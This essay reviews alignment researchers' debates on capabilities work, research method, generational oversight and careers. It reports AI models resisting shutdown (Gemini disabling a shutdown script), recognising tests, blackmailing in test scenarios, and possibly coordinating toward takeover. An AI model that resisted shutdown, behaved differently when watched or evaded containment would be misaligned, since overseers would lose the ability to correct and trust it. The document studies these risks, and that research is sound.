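Any acceleration also takes time away from people with other plans. Soares's serial-time argument applies to theory, and the critic extends it to fundraising, campaigning for a pause, and developing technology to verify how companies use computing power. Better AI systems would do little to get a bill through Congress sooner, and if models became good at lobbying, AI companies would have an advantage because they would have the best models and the most computing power.

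Finally, the critic thinks trust is a bigger obstacle than skill. Models are still sometimes sycophantic or dishonest, and nobody would hand over safety research to a system that might be lying, however skilled it was. Skill will probably improve anyway as models become more capable. If so, people who want a successful handover should work directly on alignment, for example by stopping models from recognising when they are being tested. The critic thinks speeding up progress in models' conceptual skills is an unnecessary risk when other work looks equally promising, but does not claim to know that it does net harm.

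A researcher who helped build a decision theory dataset responded to these points, agreeing that training techniques tend to spread but arguing that much useful work requires no new ones. People can record philosophers' discussions as training data, write test questions, or adapt an existing method to philosophy. Capabilities researchers had often told this researcher that a philosophy dataset was too far from the tasks customers care about to help much. The researcher compared this with teaching a model Ainu, a language with few living speakers, which could make the model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it better at doing so in English.

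The comparison works best for moral philosophy and the foundations of decision theory, where questions do not lead to testable predictions. It works less well for forecasting and strategy, which Greenblatt and Stastny also want and which would help any organisation.

The researcher's main reply is redundancy. Companies already work so hard on general skills that outsiders can add almost nothing to them, whereas they can add a lot to a neglected skill. An invented example uses Christiano's guess that 10% more researchers bring about 3% more speed. Suppose that 5,000 people work on models' general skills and 20 on their conceptual reasoning, and that a team of ten outsiders joins the 20 for five years:

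| What the outsiders' work adds | Increase in effort | Speed-up | Time gained over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual reasoning: ten researchers | 50% | 13% | 7 months |
| General skills, if a tenth of the work transfers | 0.02% | 0.006% | 3 hours |
| General skills, if all of it transfers | 0.2% | 0.06% | 1 day |
| General skills, if it yields a technique worth 1,000 researchers | 20% | 6% | 3 months |

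In the middle two rows, the side effect is tiny compared with the benefit. If the ten people worked on general skills instead, they would speed those up by only a day, and conceptual reasoning would lose the seven months they contribute. So the best reason for safety researchers to avoid working on general skills may be that it would waste their time, rather than that it would do much harm.

The critic is not reassured, because of cases like the one in the last row. Step-by-step reasoning spread because it was a simple idea that turned out to be useful almost everywhere, not because many people worked on it, and an average based on the number of researchers does not account for ideas like that. The critic also doubts that three claims are compatible: that conceptual skills are easy to improve, that they overlap with general skills, and that companies have already found all the easy improvements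 to general skills. The reply is that the overlap can be small, and that a neglected area can contain easy improvements even when a related area does not. Both positions are coherent, so the dispute depends on how far particular kinds of training transfer, and neither side offers measurements of that.

The redundancy argument, that advancing capabilities matters little if others will do it anyway, is much older than this proposal. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from Conjecture, a company founded to work on AI safety, considered the argument and found that it fell short of the high bar for work that advances capabilities. Ngo's point about the three companies in 2022 shows how the argument can mislead a whole community. It is stronger when the people making it avoid whatever the companies are racing to build, as the dataset's defenders intend to.

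On trust, the researcher replies that ordinary progress has already made models more useful for alignment. He or she finds Claude Opus 5.5 much more helpful for experimental work than Opus 4.1, even though neither is perfectly aligned. Better conceptual skills could help in a similar way while people still check the work, well before any full handover. Another commenter said that acceleration has to be weighed against the extra AI labour available for alignment before it is too late. The critic accepted that AI labour could make up for much of the lost time, but not for political work that depends on calendar time.

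The researcher raised a more serious danger that the critic had not mentioned. Some skills, such as finding weaknesses in the safeguards that contain AI systems, would help an AI system take over but are far from anything companies train for. Because nobody else is improving these skills, a small safety project could have a large effect on them. They would resemble the first row of the table, except that the seven months would be a harm. Neglect by others is therefore a good reason to work on a skill only if the skill is safe.

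*Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities*, a short proposal by WX, suggests measuring whether gains in qualities such as consistency also make models more willing or able to deceive. Without such tests, the claim that conceptual reasoning favours safety depends on the same kind of unverifiable argument that the index was built to assess.

Ngo's objections to earlier work also apply here. He thinks most research on grading hard-to-check tasks will not scale to superhuman systems. Greenblatt and Stastny's plan could still work if he is right, because it needs the skills only in systems at about the level of human experts, but it would fail if the grading already fails at that level, where slop is hardest for people to notice. In Ngo's scheme of types, making models better at conceptual reasoning is at least one step away from aligning anything, and he thinks researchers have often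 forgotten to take the remaining steps.

WebGPT also set out to improve a chosen capability, and Leo Gao's complaint about its safety argument is a simpler warning. Advocates of conceptual reasoning have a more detailed argument and a published test, but they still have to show that a higher score leads to better alignment research. Nobody has yet run the obvious experiment of giving the same open alignment problem to two models with similar general ability but different scores on the index, then having experts judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

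## Marks and Ngo on what good alignment science requires

In August 2026, Marks and Ngo argued about scientific method in the comments on *What just happened?*. Marks believed that Ngo's advice would make alignment research less scientific, and Ngo believed much the same about the research he was criticising. Marks thought Ngo's views would lead researchers to restrict their questions, skip simple methods and admire progress that nobody else can check. All three affect how much capabilities work alignment researchers do.

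### Restricted questions and secret answers

Marks does not think the line between alignment and capabilities carves "reality at its joints". Research on either keeps raising questions about the other. For instance, someone who wants to know why a model flatters people soon has to ask what the model knows and how it learned it. Marks sees many alignment researchers avoiding questions that look like "just" capabilities questions. He sympathises with their reasons but thinks avoiding these questions makes good science difficult.

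Researchers who keep their answers secret can study any question they like, but Marks thinks secrecy holds science back in other ways. He did not say what these are, but his earlier work suggests one. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* describes SHIFT, a method he helped develop. The task is to predict people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender, when gender and profession always go together in the labelled examples. SHIFT finds the parts of a language model that seem to respond to gender and switches them off. Its developers could think of only one reasonable method to compare it with. Marks later learned of a much simpler method that works about as well: deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier. If the team had kept SHIFT secret, fewer people could have noticed that the simpler method works.

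That is a single case, and MIRI's researchers reported that secrecy helped them think. Neither Marks nor Ngo offered data on how much secrecy slows a field. Ngo gives MIRI credit for withholding research even though doing so hurt the organisation, but says he is predisposed to favour scientific communication.

Ngo replied that he does not want to restrict questions, so he now proposes a more scientific approach rather than a tighter definition of alignment. By science he means forming hypotheses and testing them, or noticing something surprising and trying to explain it. He contrasts this with engineering, where the main question is whether something will work soon. He approves of research on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, abruptly learns the general rule. He also approves of research on double descent, in which a network's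 errors on new data fall, rise and fall again as the network grows. He considers double descent much more relevant to capabilities, but likes the research because people were investigating something that confused them.

Neither Marks nor Ngo would have stopped anyone from studying double descent. Ngo does still discourage the large class of projects whose main finding is that some method raised a score, including many oversight experiments. His standard is about how researchers approach a question, so it does not limit how much their work speeds up AI. Research driven entirely by curiosity could meet it and still accelerate AI a great deal.

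### The case for simple methods first

When Ngo criticized RLHF, Marks took him to be asking why Christiano did RLHF first if he really wanted to study debate. Marks thinks this attitude is bad for science. If debate seemed to work and nobody had studied RLHF, researchers could not tell whether the arguments had helped or the human labels alone had produced the result.

To find out, researchers could train several copies of one model with the same number of human judgements and the same computing power, changing one thing at a time. They would then test every copy on questions whose answers they had kept out of the training. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

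| What the judge has during training | Model's accuracy afterwards | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| No judge and no further training | 60% | |
| The answer, for three minutes (RLHF) | 70% | Human labels |
| The answer, for ten minutes | 72% | Extra time |
| The answer and one AI adviser defending it, for ten minutes | 74% | An AI-written argument |
| The answer and two AI debaters, for ten minutes | 76% | An opponent |

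Debate scores 16 percentage points higher than the untrained model. Human labels account for 10 of those points, extra time for 2, and the presence of any AI-written argument for another 2. Only the remaining 2 come from having an opponent, the feature that makes it a debate. A final copy of the model, trained on the correct answers, would show the highest score to expect.

Chance could easily produce a difference of 2 points. If the last two models in the table each answered a separate set of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference between them would be nearly 4 points. Each model would have to answer about 3,600 questions to bring that margin below 2 points. Giving both models the same questions would help, but the researchers would also have to repeat the training, because two runs of the same method can turn out differently.

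Researchers also need to take as much care with the simple method as with the new one. Marks wants them to outperform the best existing method, not just the best one they know of. A team that tunes debate for a month and runs RLHF once with standard settings will make debate look better than it is. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model with debate, they included a simple baseline in which an AI judge worked alone.

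Marks's argument justifies some parts of the history of RLHF better than others. Researchers need a baseline, but nobody has to put it in a product, and the 2017 version was already good enough for comparing methods on video games. But a strong baseline is one that somebody has worked hard to improve, so Marks's standard gives no obvious point at which to stop improving RLHF. A researcher could sincerely follow it for years while doing work that mostly helps products.

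Ngo answered that researchers should not focus on methods at all, because finding out whether something works gives "very low-dimensional information". He saw the same preoccupation with whether methods work in Marks's talk of baselines. He thinks studying debate could teach people an extraordinary number of interesting things that a researcher with a fixed goal would miss. He often pictures Darwin staring at birds and beetles that other people found mundane.

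With the same experiment, a researcher who took Ngo's advice might spend most of the time reading the debates, looking for the kinds of lie that survive questioning or the moment when judges change their minds. This would produce much more information than five percentages, but any explanation would still need a test. If debate seems to help because opponents expose false assumptions, the researcher could delete those rebuttals and see whether the benefit disappears, which would add another row to the table. Marks's comparisons also test which part of debate causes the gain. But they only test causes somebody has already thought of, and Ngo's kind of observation is a good way to find others.

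Ngo's hopes for debate are still a prediction. He calls debate the only approach to scalable oversight with substantive theoretical results. But he has not tried to evaluate Irving's analysis based on complexity theory, and has so far seen nothing in it that he considers a significant insight, though cross-examination probably comes closest. He also knows of only two attempts at more principled oversight research at OpenAI, and neither went very far.

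### Practical use as a test of progress

Marks also thinks that Ngo overestimates how well anyone, including Ngo, can recognise real progress by argument alone, and that this leaves people open to intellectual fads. Marks gave the reasoning behind this view earlier, in his post on interpretability, which starts from two worries.

The first worry is that an insight may be an illusion. Saliency maps are supposed to show which parts of a picture a classifier relied on, and they often highlight plausible places, such as a bird's eye and beak. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues applied the technique to an untrained network with random weights, and the maps looked just as convincing. They seemed to be detecting little more than edges. The second worry is that an insight may be true but unimportant. Marks imagines a rounding quirk in an old language model that makes its internal representation of the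 phrase "tough luck" very slightly too large.

Both are less likely if the insight lets researchers solve a problem that nobody else can. Marks says the goal of the task must not refer to interpretability. Making a model more honest would count, but finding the circuit behind some behaviour would not. The task can be a toy, as long as the method beats rival methods with access to the same resources. For honesty, the rival methods include telling the model to be honest, showing it honest examples and training it on them. Marks applies the test to his own method, SHIFT, and will worry that it is only "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where it succeeds and deleting words fails.

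Other researchers have made similar arguments. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Stephen Casper said that engineering applications give a field good signals of whether it is making progress. Barez, Haklay and colleagues argue in a position paper that interpretability should be judged by whether its insights support concrete decisions outside the field. Marks narrowed his advice in a follow-up, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. If people can readily detect a problem from a model's behaviour, he expects ordinary machine learning to handle it better than interpretability would, so he advises interpretability researchers to choose problems that behaviour does not reveal.

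In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford observes that the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones that can directly improve models. A field that judges itself by practical success may therefore drift towards capabilities work, which is a drawback for anyone worried about acceleration. Researchers can limit this drift by choosing tasks such as honesty, which Hendrycks's rule also allows.

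Marks found it telling that Ngo often praises interpretability, even though many people in that field consider it unhealthy and full of illusory progress. Ngo answered that he mostly means Chris Olah's early work on circuits and the research that followed directly from it, not the typical paper. He also thinks a few people in agent foundations are making very important progress, but finds the reasons hard to convey. He told Marks that he now understands why a field often takes decades to recognise a breakthrough.

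Ngo's view seems to have changed. In *Defining alignment research*, he expected big breakthroughs to be fairly simple and "easy to recognize", like a new theory in physics that makes precise predictions. That made him optimistic that people could check alignment research done by AI. The two statements are compatible if a theory is easy to check for those who learn it but most of the field never learns it. Slow recognition is still a serious practical problem if powerful AI is only a few years away. Ngo advises his colleagues to panic less about short timelines, so he has less reason to worry about slow recognition.

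Practical success can be strong evidence for a theory even when the lack of it is only weak evidence against, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 5 of 100 theories with few supporters are right. Within two years, 30% of the right theories lead to a practical success, and so do 2% of the wrong ones, through luck or weak rivals. That makes 1.5 successes from right theories and 1.9 from wrong ones, so a success raises a theory's chance of being right from 5% to 44%, while the lack of one lowers it to 3.6%. This supports both Marks's test as a way to find work that deserves more investment and Ngo's refusal to write off work that has not yet passed it. But a lack of recognition does not make a theory more likely to be right, and people are much more likely to remember the neglected theories that succeeded than the ones that did not.

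Some readers of Marks's post preferred to judge a theory's promise by its elegance. One thought that elegance was the best way to predict that information theory would be useful far beyond telephone engineering. Someone replied that many elegant mathematical structures have no use, and that an elegant framework with no applications after a reasonable time is unlikely ever to have any.

### Curiosity and pragmatism in interpretability

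Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already put ideas like Marks's into practice, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes. The team had given up completely reverse-engineering neural networks as its main goal. It now recommends choosing a "North Star", a stepping stone towards making AGI safe, and a proxy task that measures progress towards it on today's models. The team says its proxy tasks are extremely similar to Marks's downstream applications. It adds the North Star because success on a task can show that an insight is true without showing that it matters.

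Nanda's team learned this from sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many separate features in the hope that each will match a concept people understand. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the original activity. The measurements improved, but the team couldn't tell how useful the improvement was. Practical tasks were much more informative. For example, the researchers had predicted that classifiers built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. The features were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but the team decided that this did not justify so much of the field's effort.

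It also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning before trying anything more elaborate, and found that the model was confused about whether finishing its task took priority over shutting down. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

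In the first comment under the post, Ngo argued that asking how a project will have an impact within ten years steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo clarified that he does not think human survival depends on someone working out intelligence from first principles. He thinks engineering can reduce risk, but only if we are lucky, and that it can also do harm. To be "robustly positive", he said, research has to aim at something principled. Shah thought the engineering work was clearly beneficial on balance, and pointed out that Ngo's category of engineering includes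 much of what most people call science.

Another commenter raised a harder objection, that open-ended curiosity had driven AI progress until perhaps the last few years and so had helped cause the danger. Ngo answered that researchers in the field's first decades were trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning researchers paused that effort to pursue more measurable results. He admitted that this was not fully satisfactory, because such a story is easy to fit to the past. The commenter seems to have a point, since Ngo himself says that the work on double descent, which was driven by curiosity, is relevant to capabilities.

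Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic takes an approach between the two positions. Its members follow their curiosity first and use a measurable task mainly to check what they find. One project began when someone wondered what would happen if they made Claude Sonnet 4.5 believe it was in real use. Anthropic's existing tests had found no misaligned behaviour in the model, apparently because it recognised when it was being tested. When the team subtracted a pattern in the network's activity related to being tested, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than those from sparse autoencoders. The pattern may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that removing it caused the behaviour instead of revealing it, but Nanda's team considers this unlikely.

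Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and wants part of the field to do it. But the team thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, and recommends checking for progress after about two weeks. It makes an exception for teams like Lindsey's, which have unusually good judgement and early access to new models. The disagreement with Ngo is therefore partly about how many people can explore productively without a target, and neither side has figures on that.

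### Building each generation with help from the last

Marks asked Ngo to address the plan behind much of current safety work, which is to develop AI systems in successive generations and use each one to help make the next one safe. For simplicity he calls them AI-1, AI-2 and so on. The plan works if two conditions hold for every AI-N:

1. AI-N does not successfully take over.
2. AI-N is useful enough to help ensure that both conditions hold for AI-(N+1). It has to be capable enough to do this work, and it must not sabotage it.

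The first condition holds today because AI systems cannot take over. Later, it will depend on how well the world has prepared for cyberattacks, how good the safeguards are and whether the systems are inclined to take over. Marks's basic case for scalable oversight is that he expects much of the necessary work to be hard to score, such as investigating an incident and writing an accurate report about it.

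It also explains why he cares about small improvements. If each generation has a 95% chance of meeting both conditions, and the chances are independent, the chance that ten generations in a row meet them is about 60%. With a 99% chance for each generation, it is about 90%.

Ngo objected that nobody has a solid signal of how close an AI system is to taking over, so a company can keep believing that its plan is working until it fails. A good record doesn't help much. Suppose one plan carries a 1% risk of takeover in each generation, while another carries no risk for five generations and a 50% risk in the sixth, when the systems first become capable of takeover. The first plan has a 95% chance of getting through five generations safely, and the second is certain to. Five safe generations are therefore very slight evidence that a company's plan is the second, more dangerous kind.

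Researchers would need some other warning, and commenters disagreed about whether interpretability can give one. One pointed out that Anthropic had seen a feature related to concealed or deceptive actions activate in Claude Mythos Preview while the model wrote the line that triggered an exploit. Another offered to bet $90 against $10 that in 30 years people will agree that no technique of this period came close to tracking deception reliably. The tests of Sonnet 4.5 support both commenters, because the standard tests were falsely reassuring and researchers discovered this by looking inside the model.

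Ngo suggested, as a better criterion, that AI-N should not gain more power on its own behalf than people gain from using it. He acknowledged that it is hard to say what counts as control. He compared the problem to that of a British governor of India, who was vastly outnumbered and could rule only as long as the Indian population stayed divided. Copies of a single AI model may be able to act together much more easily. Ngo thinks Anthropic makes this worse by giving every Claude the same strong, aligned character, because the copies would then cooperate more reliably and could all fail in the same way. He also guessed that Anthropic has no compelling reason to believe Claude has not already subverted part of Anthropic's computing infrastructure. He gave no evidence that this has happened, but argued that Anthropic might not be able to tell. Marks did not answer the objection in the comments,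 and the two agreed to continue in person.

### Where they agree

Marks and Ngo agree on more than their long exchange suggests. Both accept capabilities questions as part of alignment science, and both distrust much of interpretability. They also agree that people are bad at judging the impact of their own work. Marks adds that this is partly because the effects of doing something are easier to see than the effects of holding back.

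Marks and Ngo disagree about what to do with a method that works for reasons nobody understands. Marks would use it, compare it with simpler methods and build on it, because the next generation needs whatever help is available. Ngo would not rely on it. He asked Marks to avoid the words "safe" and "aligned" for a moment and work out which specific properties of today's systems will carry over to much more capable ones.

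### A test case: *Teaching Claude Why*

Anthropic studied a smaller version of that question in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), which asked which kinds of training make good behaviour carry over to situations unlike the training examples. The researchers used a test in which a model can misbehave to achieve a goal, for instance by blackmailing someone.

They first trained the model on good responses to scenarios like those in the test. According to Clauday's summary of the work, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the same responses also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%.

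The researchers then tried material that looked much less like the test. According to Apolo, they split Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, into separate principles and used these to generate hard situations. In the resulting conversations, a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI itself is not tempted. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this material improved the score as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably reduced misbehaviour by more than a factor of three.

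The most important result was that training on cases close to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Anthropic called such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on the advice conversations, documents and stories did improve alignment more widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, fits the same pattern. It had learned from artificial temptations and almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations.

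Marks's rules explain much of why the study was informative. Because the researchers tried the simple method, they could show that the advice conversations had a larger effect with far less text. The audits gave an independent check on whether the improvement was real.

The study also supports Ngo's complaint about asking only whether something works. Anyone who looked only at the test score would have considered Sonnet 4.5 a success. The researchers found out more by asking what a model learns from its training, though they have only part of an answer. They suggest that the advice conversations teach ethical reasoning and not just correct answers, but these conversations differ from the test scenarios in several other ways, including who faces the dilemma. Comparing the same responses with and without deliberation is a cleaner test, but it shows only which training data work better, not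 what changes inside the model.

A related Anthropic experiment comes closer to the science Ngo wants. Two models first read different documents about cheese. One set attributed certain preferences to valuing affordability, and the other attributed them to pro-American values. Both models then received the same training on those preferences. Afterwards, each applied the value from its own documents more widely. The researchers changed only the documents and could predict how the models would generalise from ambiguous examples. The experiment used a toy task, but Marks also accepts such tasks.

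How training generalises is as much a question for capabilities research as for alignment. Developers would benefit if they could teach programming or medicine with a twenty-eighth of the data, although nobody has shown that these methods work for such skills. A researcher who avoided capabilities questions could not have studied this subject, and keeping the results secret would have stopped other companies from learning that training on their own tests can hide misalignment.

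The study does not answer Ngo's objection about takeover. The audits measure behaviour, and a model can behave well because it recognises a test, as Sonnet 4.5 did. Successful training would also give every copy of Claude a more consistent character, which Ngo fears could let the copies act together. Researchers could make some progress if, before testing the next model, they wrote down the situations in which they expect its training to fail. Correct predictions would give Marks a practical tool for the next generation and Ngo some evidence that the researchers understand what they are building.

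## Who should do alignment research, where, and what they should publish

Ngo and Marks also give different career advice. Marks is trying to get more good safety work done. In the comments on *What just happened?*, he names the employers he would recommend and explains how he thinks about publishing. Ngo is trying to build a community that notices when it is fooling itself, and he mostly asks researchers to become less dependent on the AI companies and to explain their decisions in public.

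### Inside the companies or outside them

Marks thinks speeding up a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way for someone to improve the world. He suggests joining a company's safety team or an outside organisation. The outside organisations he names include METR, which measures what AI systems can do; the research groups Redwood, Truthful AI and Transluce; and the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. He finds it plausible that some people on company safety teams should leave for these organisations, but says this depends on the person.

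He doubts one popular reason for joining a company, that safety-minded employees can pressure its leaders. He expects employees to lose influence as AI systems take over more of the research. At Anthropic, he says, leaders have generally responded to good arguments, so better evidence matters much more than extra pressure. If they have only tricked him into believing this, he adds, they would probably trick a newcomer too. He also warns job seekers that people at AI companies may overstate the good their employer does, and he advises talking to thoughtful outsiders, which is also a sensible way to check his own account of Anthropic.

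He thinks company safety researchers who can do both would ideally rotate between longer-term research and production work, meaning alignment work on the models the company sells. Researchers doing production work can find simple improvements, such as training tasks that are harder to cheat on. They also learn how training generalises and how to get a safety method into a real product quickly. But companies can often assign this work to staff with no particular interest in safety, so a safety researcher who takes it on may add little, or may just free a colleague to work on capabilities.

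In *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, Halberstadt (2026) argues more broadly for taking company jobs. Many talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. If a worried researcher turns down an alignment job, someone equally good who doesn't care about existential risk will take it, and the company will not slow down. The worried researcher could at least have steered the work towards methods that might help with superintelligence, instead of hiding the faults of current models without fixing them.

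This argument, like the claim that someone else would have launched ChatGPT, is weaker for a group than for one person. Suppose a company has 20 alignment jobs and 60 qualified applicants, 45 of whom worry about existential risk. If one of the 45 withdraws, the company still fills every job. If all 45 withdraw, it has only 15 qualified applicants left, so it must leave five jobs empty or lower its standards. Joint refusal would probably slow the company down, but that might not be a good result, because nobody on its alignment team would be worried about existential risk.

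Employers can also limit what researchers say. A commenter who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that the company closely monitored all external communication. The team refused requests or edited content that might cause controversy online. Staff guided researchers to answer questions about existential risk by calling such talk unhelpful alarmism, saying that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, and turning the conversation to health or climate. Relaxing this approach took months of internal campaigning. The commenter said that the resistance came from the middle layers of the organisation rather than the top, and that matters steadily improved as safety became more respectable. This is only one person's recollection, but outsiders would find such pressure hard to see.

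Researchers may also censor themselves. While writing his essay, Ngo discovered that he had once strongly downvoted a forum post that touched on the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and he now finds this horrifying.

Trying to restate Ngo's view, Marks suggested another possible harm. Even if Marks's own research is valuable, calling it "AI safety" lends that name credibility, and a recruiter could then use the name to attract people to capabilities jobs. Marks thought this made a lot of sense, but he avoids public disputes about groups because he wants readers to take what he writes at face value. Ngo replied that the restatement captured only part of his concern. If researchers merely dropped the label, the reasoning that let companies take it over would remain.

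### Working for a public institute

Irving left the companies for the UK institute. According to the statement quoted in *What just happened?*, he had hoped that the safety benefits of work inside the companies would outweigh the risks of speeding up AI. He still thinks the arguments for this are correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". Someone can accept Christiano's defence of RLHF and still prefer an employer that does not sell AI models.

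A public institute removes the most direct conflict of interest, because its income does not depend on how well a model sells. It can also support researchers outside government. But it depends on companies or legal powers for access to unreleased models, and a new government can change its priorities. Ngo gives Irving and Christiano only a little credit for moving into government, because they exchanged one kind of power for another. One commenter pointed out that Christiano now spends much less time on government work to do more theory, which he left OpenAI to pursue at the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

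Another commenter went further than Marks, arguing that most of Anthropic's technical staff would probably have a lot more impact at an independent or government evaluator. Visible problems attract other people's effort, so improving everyone's knowledge of a danger can do more than fixing one fault. Evaluators must be willing to study capabilities, since they have to find out what a model can do, but they seldom need to train a more capable one.

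### Ngo's rules for accountability

Ngo wants individuals to consider how honestly someone discusses past decisions before working for, funding or associating with them. He does not propose a central body to judge researchers, because he thinks the field has no institution reliable enough.

He compares many arguments about small, well-aimed improvements to plans for timing a stock market bubble. An investor may think prices are too high but buy anyway, expecting to sell before they fall. Each investor who does this enlarges the bubble and has to guess what the others will do. Researchers who help an AI company a little now, hoping to make it safer later, are in a similar position. They too have to predict people who are reacting to the same events with much the same reasoning.

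Ngo therefore suggests that researchers choose as if they were deciding for many people. Others may copy them, and their choices help set norms for the field. People who reason alike will also tend to make the same choice even if they never communicate. Ngo thinks underestimating your influence is worse than overestimating it, because your decision then matters more than you realised. Someone who followed this rule would be less likely to join an unethical organisation in the hope of limiting its harm, and would avoid research that helps only if few people do it.

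Ngo's rule is hard to apply because it is unclear who the many people are. One commenter imagined everyone who fears AI leaving the companies, so that only people without that fear would build it. A second commenter noticed that this argument used Ngo's own rule to reach the opposite conclusion. In the hiring example, the 45 worried applicants could follow the rule and still disagree, because they would have to compare a slower company with a more careful one. But if they follow the rule, they can't assume that their own choice makes no difference.

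Ngo admits that the rule is blunt, especially for people in unusual positions. For complicated decisions, he wants people to state publicly which beliefs their choice depends on, and to say so if those beliefs turn out to be wrong or they change their minds. He prefers statements by individuals because no specific person is accountable for a group statement. For example, he argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded much more easily when Anthropic began to push the frontier. Ngo says no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the change.

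Halberstadt disagrees with Ngo about company jobs but makes a very similar recommendation, that new employees set out their red lines publicly before they start. Halberstadt expects a resignation to carry far more weight than a claim to have turned down a job, especially if several employees coordinate. The wording of a red line matters a lot, because an employee who writes "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" can redefine recklessness a little every year. Other people can check a more specific commitment, such as "I will leave if the company releases a model that outside testers have not examined."

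Ngo also wants influential people to write honest retrospectives. He gives Christiano some credit for his account of RLHF and considers Irving's explanation of his move to government the closest Irving has come to writing one. He says that almost all the others with the most influence over the field, including Yudkowsky, have not written one. He promises to discuss his own mistakes in later essays. Critics now use Christiano's retrospective as a main piece of evidence against him, while people who wrote nothing are harder to criticise. Ngo recognises this problem and thanks Christiano for leaving a record. A community that wants more retrospectives would have to treat people who write them better than people who stay silent.

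### Would these rules exclude useful work?

Ngo's strictest proposal is that when someone defends their work with a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and that claim is very hard to evaluate, the community should assume by default that they are rationalizing. He would make an exception for people who have shown a lot of integrity, such as those others can trust to expose bad behaviour by their employer.

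A commenter replied that reasoning about counterfactuals is hard and rationalization is probably common, but saw no great alternative. The commenter preferred people doing their best to reason about such questions over norms so strict that they require conformity and exclude too many promising strategies. Ngo answered that researchers who cannot think of an alternative to the field's existing strategy should "go sit on a beach somewhere". The commenter thought the field's good work far outweighed the bad, so it would do harm if everyone stopped working.

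An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose 100 projects rest on arguments of this kind, and 40 of the arguments are sound while 60 are rationalizations. If each sound project does one unit of good and each of the others does half a unit of harm, the total is 10 units of good, and Ngo's rule would prevent that gain. If each of the others does a full unit of harm, the total is minus 20 and the rule helps. Exempting trusted people improves the result only if the community can recognise who is trustworthy. Ngo himself says that it has often mistaken altruism, such as large donations or a vegan diet, for integrity.

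Another weakness of the rule is that refusing a job or withholding a result also depends on a counterfactual. Someone who declines to work on RLHF believes that this will make the world safer, which is also hard to check. To apply the rule fairly, the community would have to be equally suspicious of arguments for restraint. Ngo can reply that people seldom gain money or power from restraint, so they have less reason to deceive themselves. That is true of most people, although they may value the reputation for integrity that restraint can bring. One commenter suggested that Ngo's criticisms had probably won him more respect than he had at OpenAI.

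### Rewards and funding

Kulveit, whose own group had paid for its restraint, would rather change the rewards than rely on repeated sacrifice by individuals.

Self-interest alone gives researchers little reason to accept lower pay to work on alignment. Suppose a researcher could reduce everyone's risk of dying from AI by one in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives on average. But someone willing to pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death would pay only about $100 to reduce their own risk by one in 100,000. If the work means earning $200,000 a year less than at an AI company, nearly all the motivation has to come from concern for others, or from money and respect that other people provide.

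Kulveit argued that the community often gives that respect to the wrong people. Ngo had praised Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then publicly warned about its conduct. Kulveit pointed out that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo might never have joined the company, but then few people would have noticed him. Ngo accepted that this also applies to him, since he has prestige and money from working at OpenAI. He said it should make people more sceptical of him and the strategies he recommends.

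Commenters disagreed about how the community treats people who stay away from AI companies. One said that talks and podcasts favour current and former company employees over researchers such as Scott Garrabrant, who works on agent foundations. Habryka replied that in his circle a company job badly damages a person's reputation, and that he is much more likely to invite Garrabrant to an event. A third commenter thought both were right about different circles, because outside Habryka's, company employees look like the experts and have the money. Someone also suggested that former employees should first give talks about why they joined and why they didn't leave sooner.

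Changing who funds researchers would matter more than changing who gets invited. One commenter expected that if Anthropic gave away $5 billion next year, the money would go to people with good connections or high status. Those people would then have jobs to offer, and new graduates would follow them. The same commenter could do significant work only after getting a grant and an official title. Ngo wants researchers to be financially independent, but he doesn't say who should pay them. He thinks a small group could grow quickly, as the early rationalist community did.

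A different proposal would merge METR, Redwood, ARC and several other groups into one large organisation, with a leader who decides how to divide staff and money. The commenter who suggested it thinks junior researchers often copy a respected group's project without understanding the reasons for it. Redwood, for example, worked on AI control for reasons specific to its situation. Many newcomers then started experiments within days, when they might have done better to spend six weeks reading and two weeks writing proposals. A single organisation could assign people to useful tasks and ensure that they understood the purpose. But one leader's mistake could also spread across the whole field, contrary to the independence Ngo wants. The commenter was not sure the merger would be an improvement, and another commenter pointed out that mergers are rare among nonprofits.

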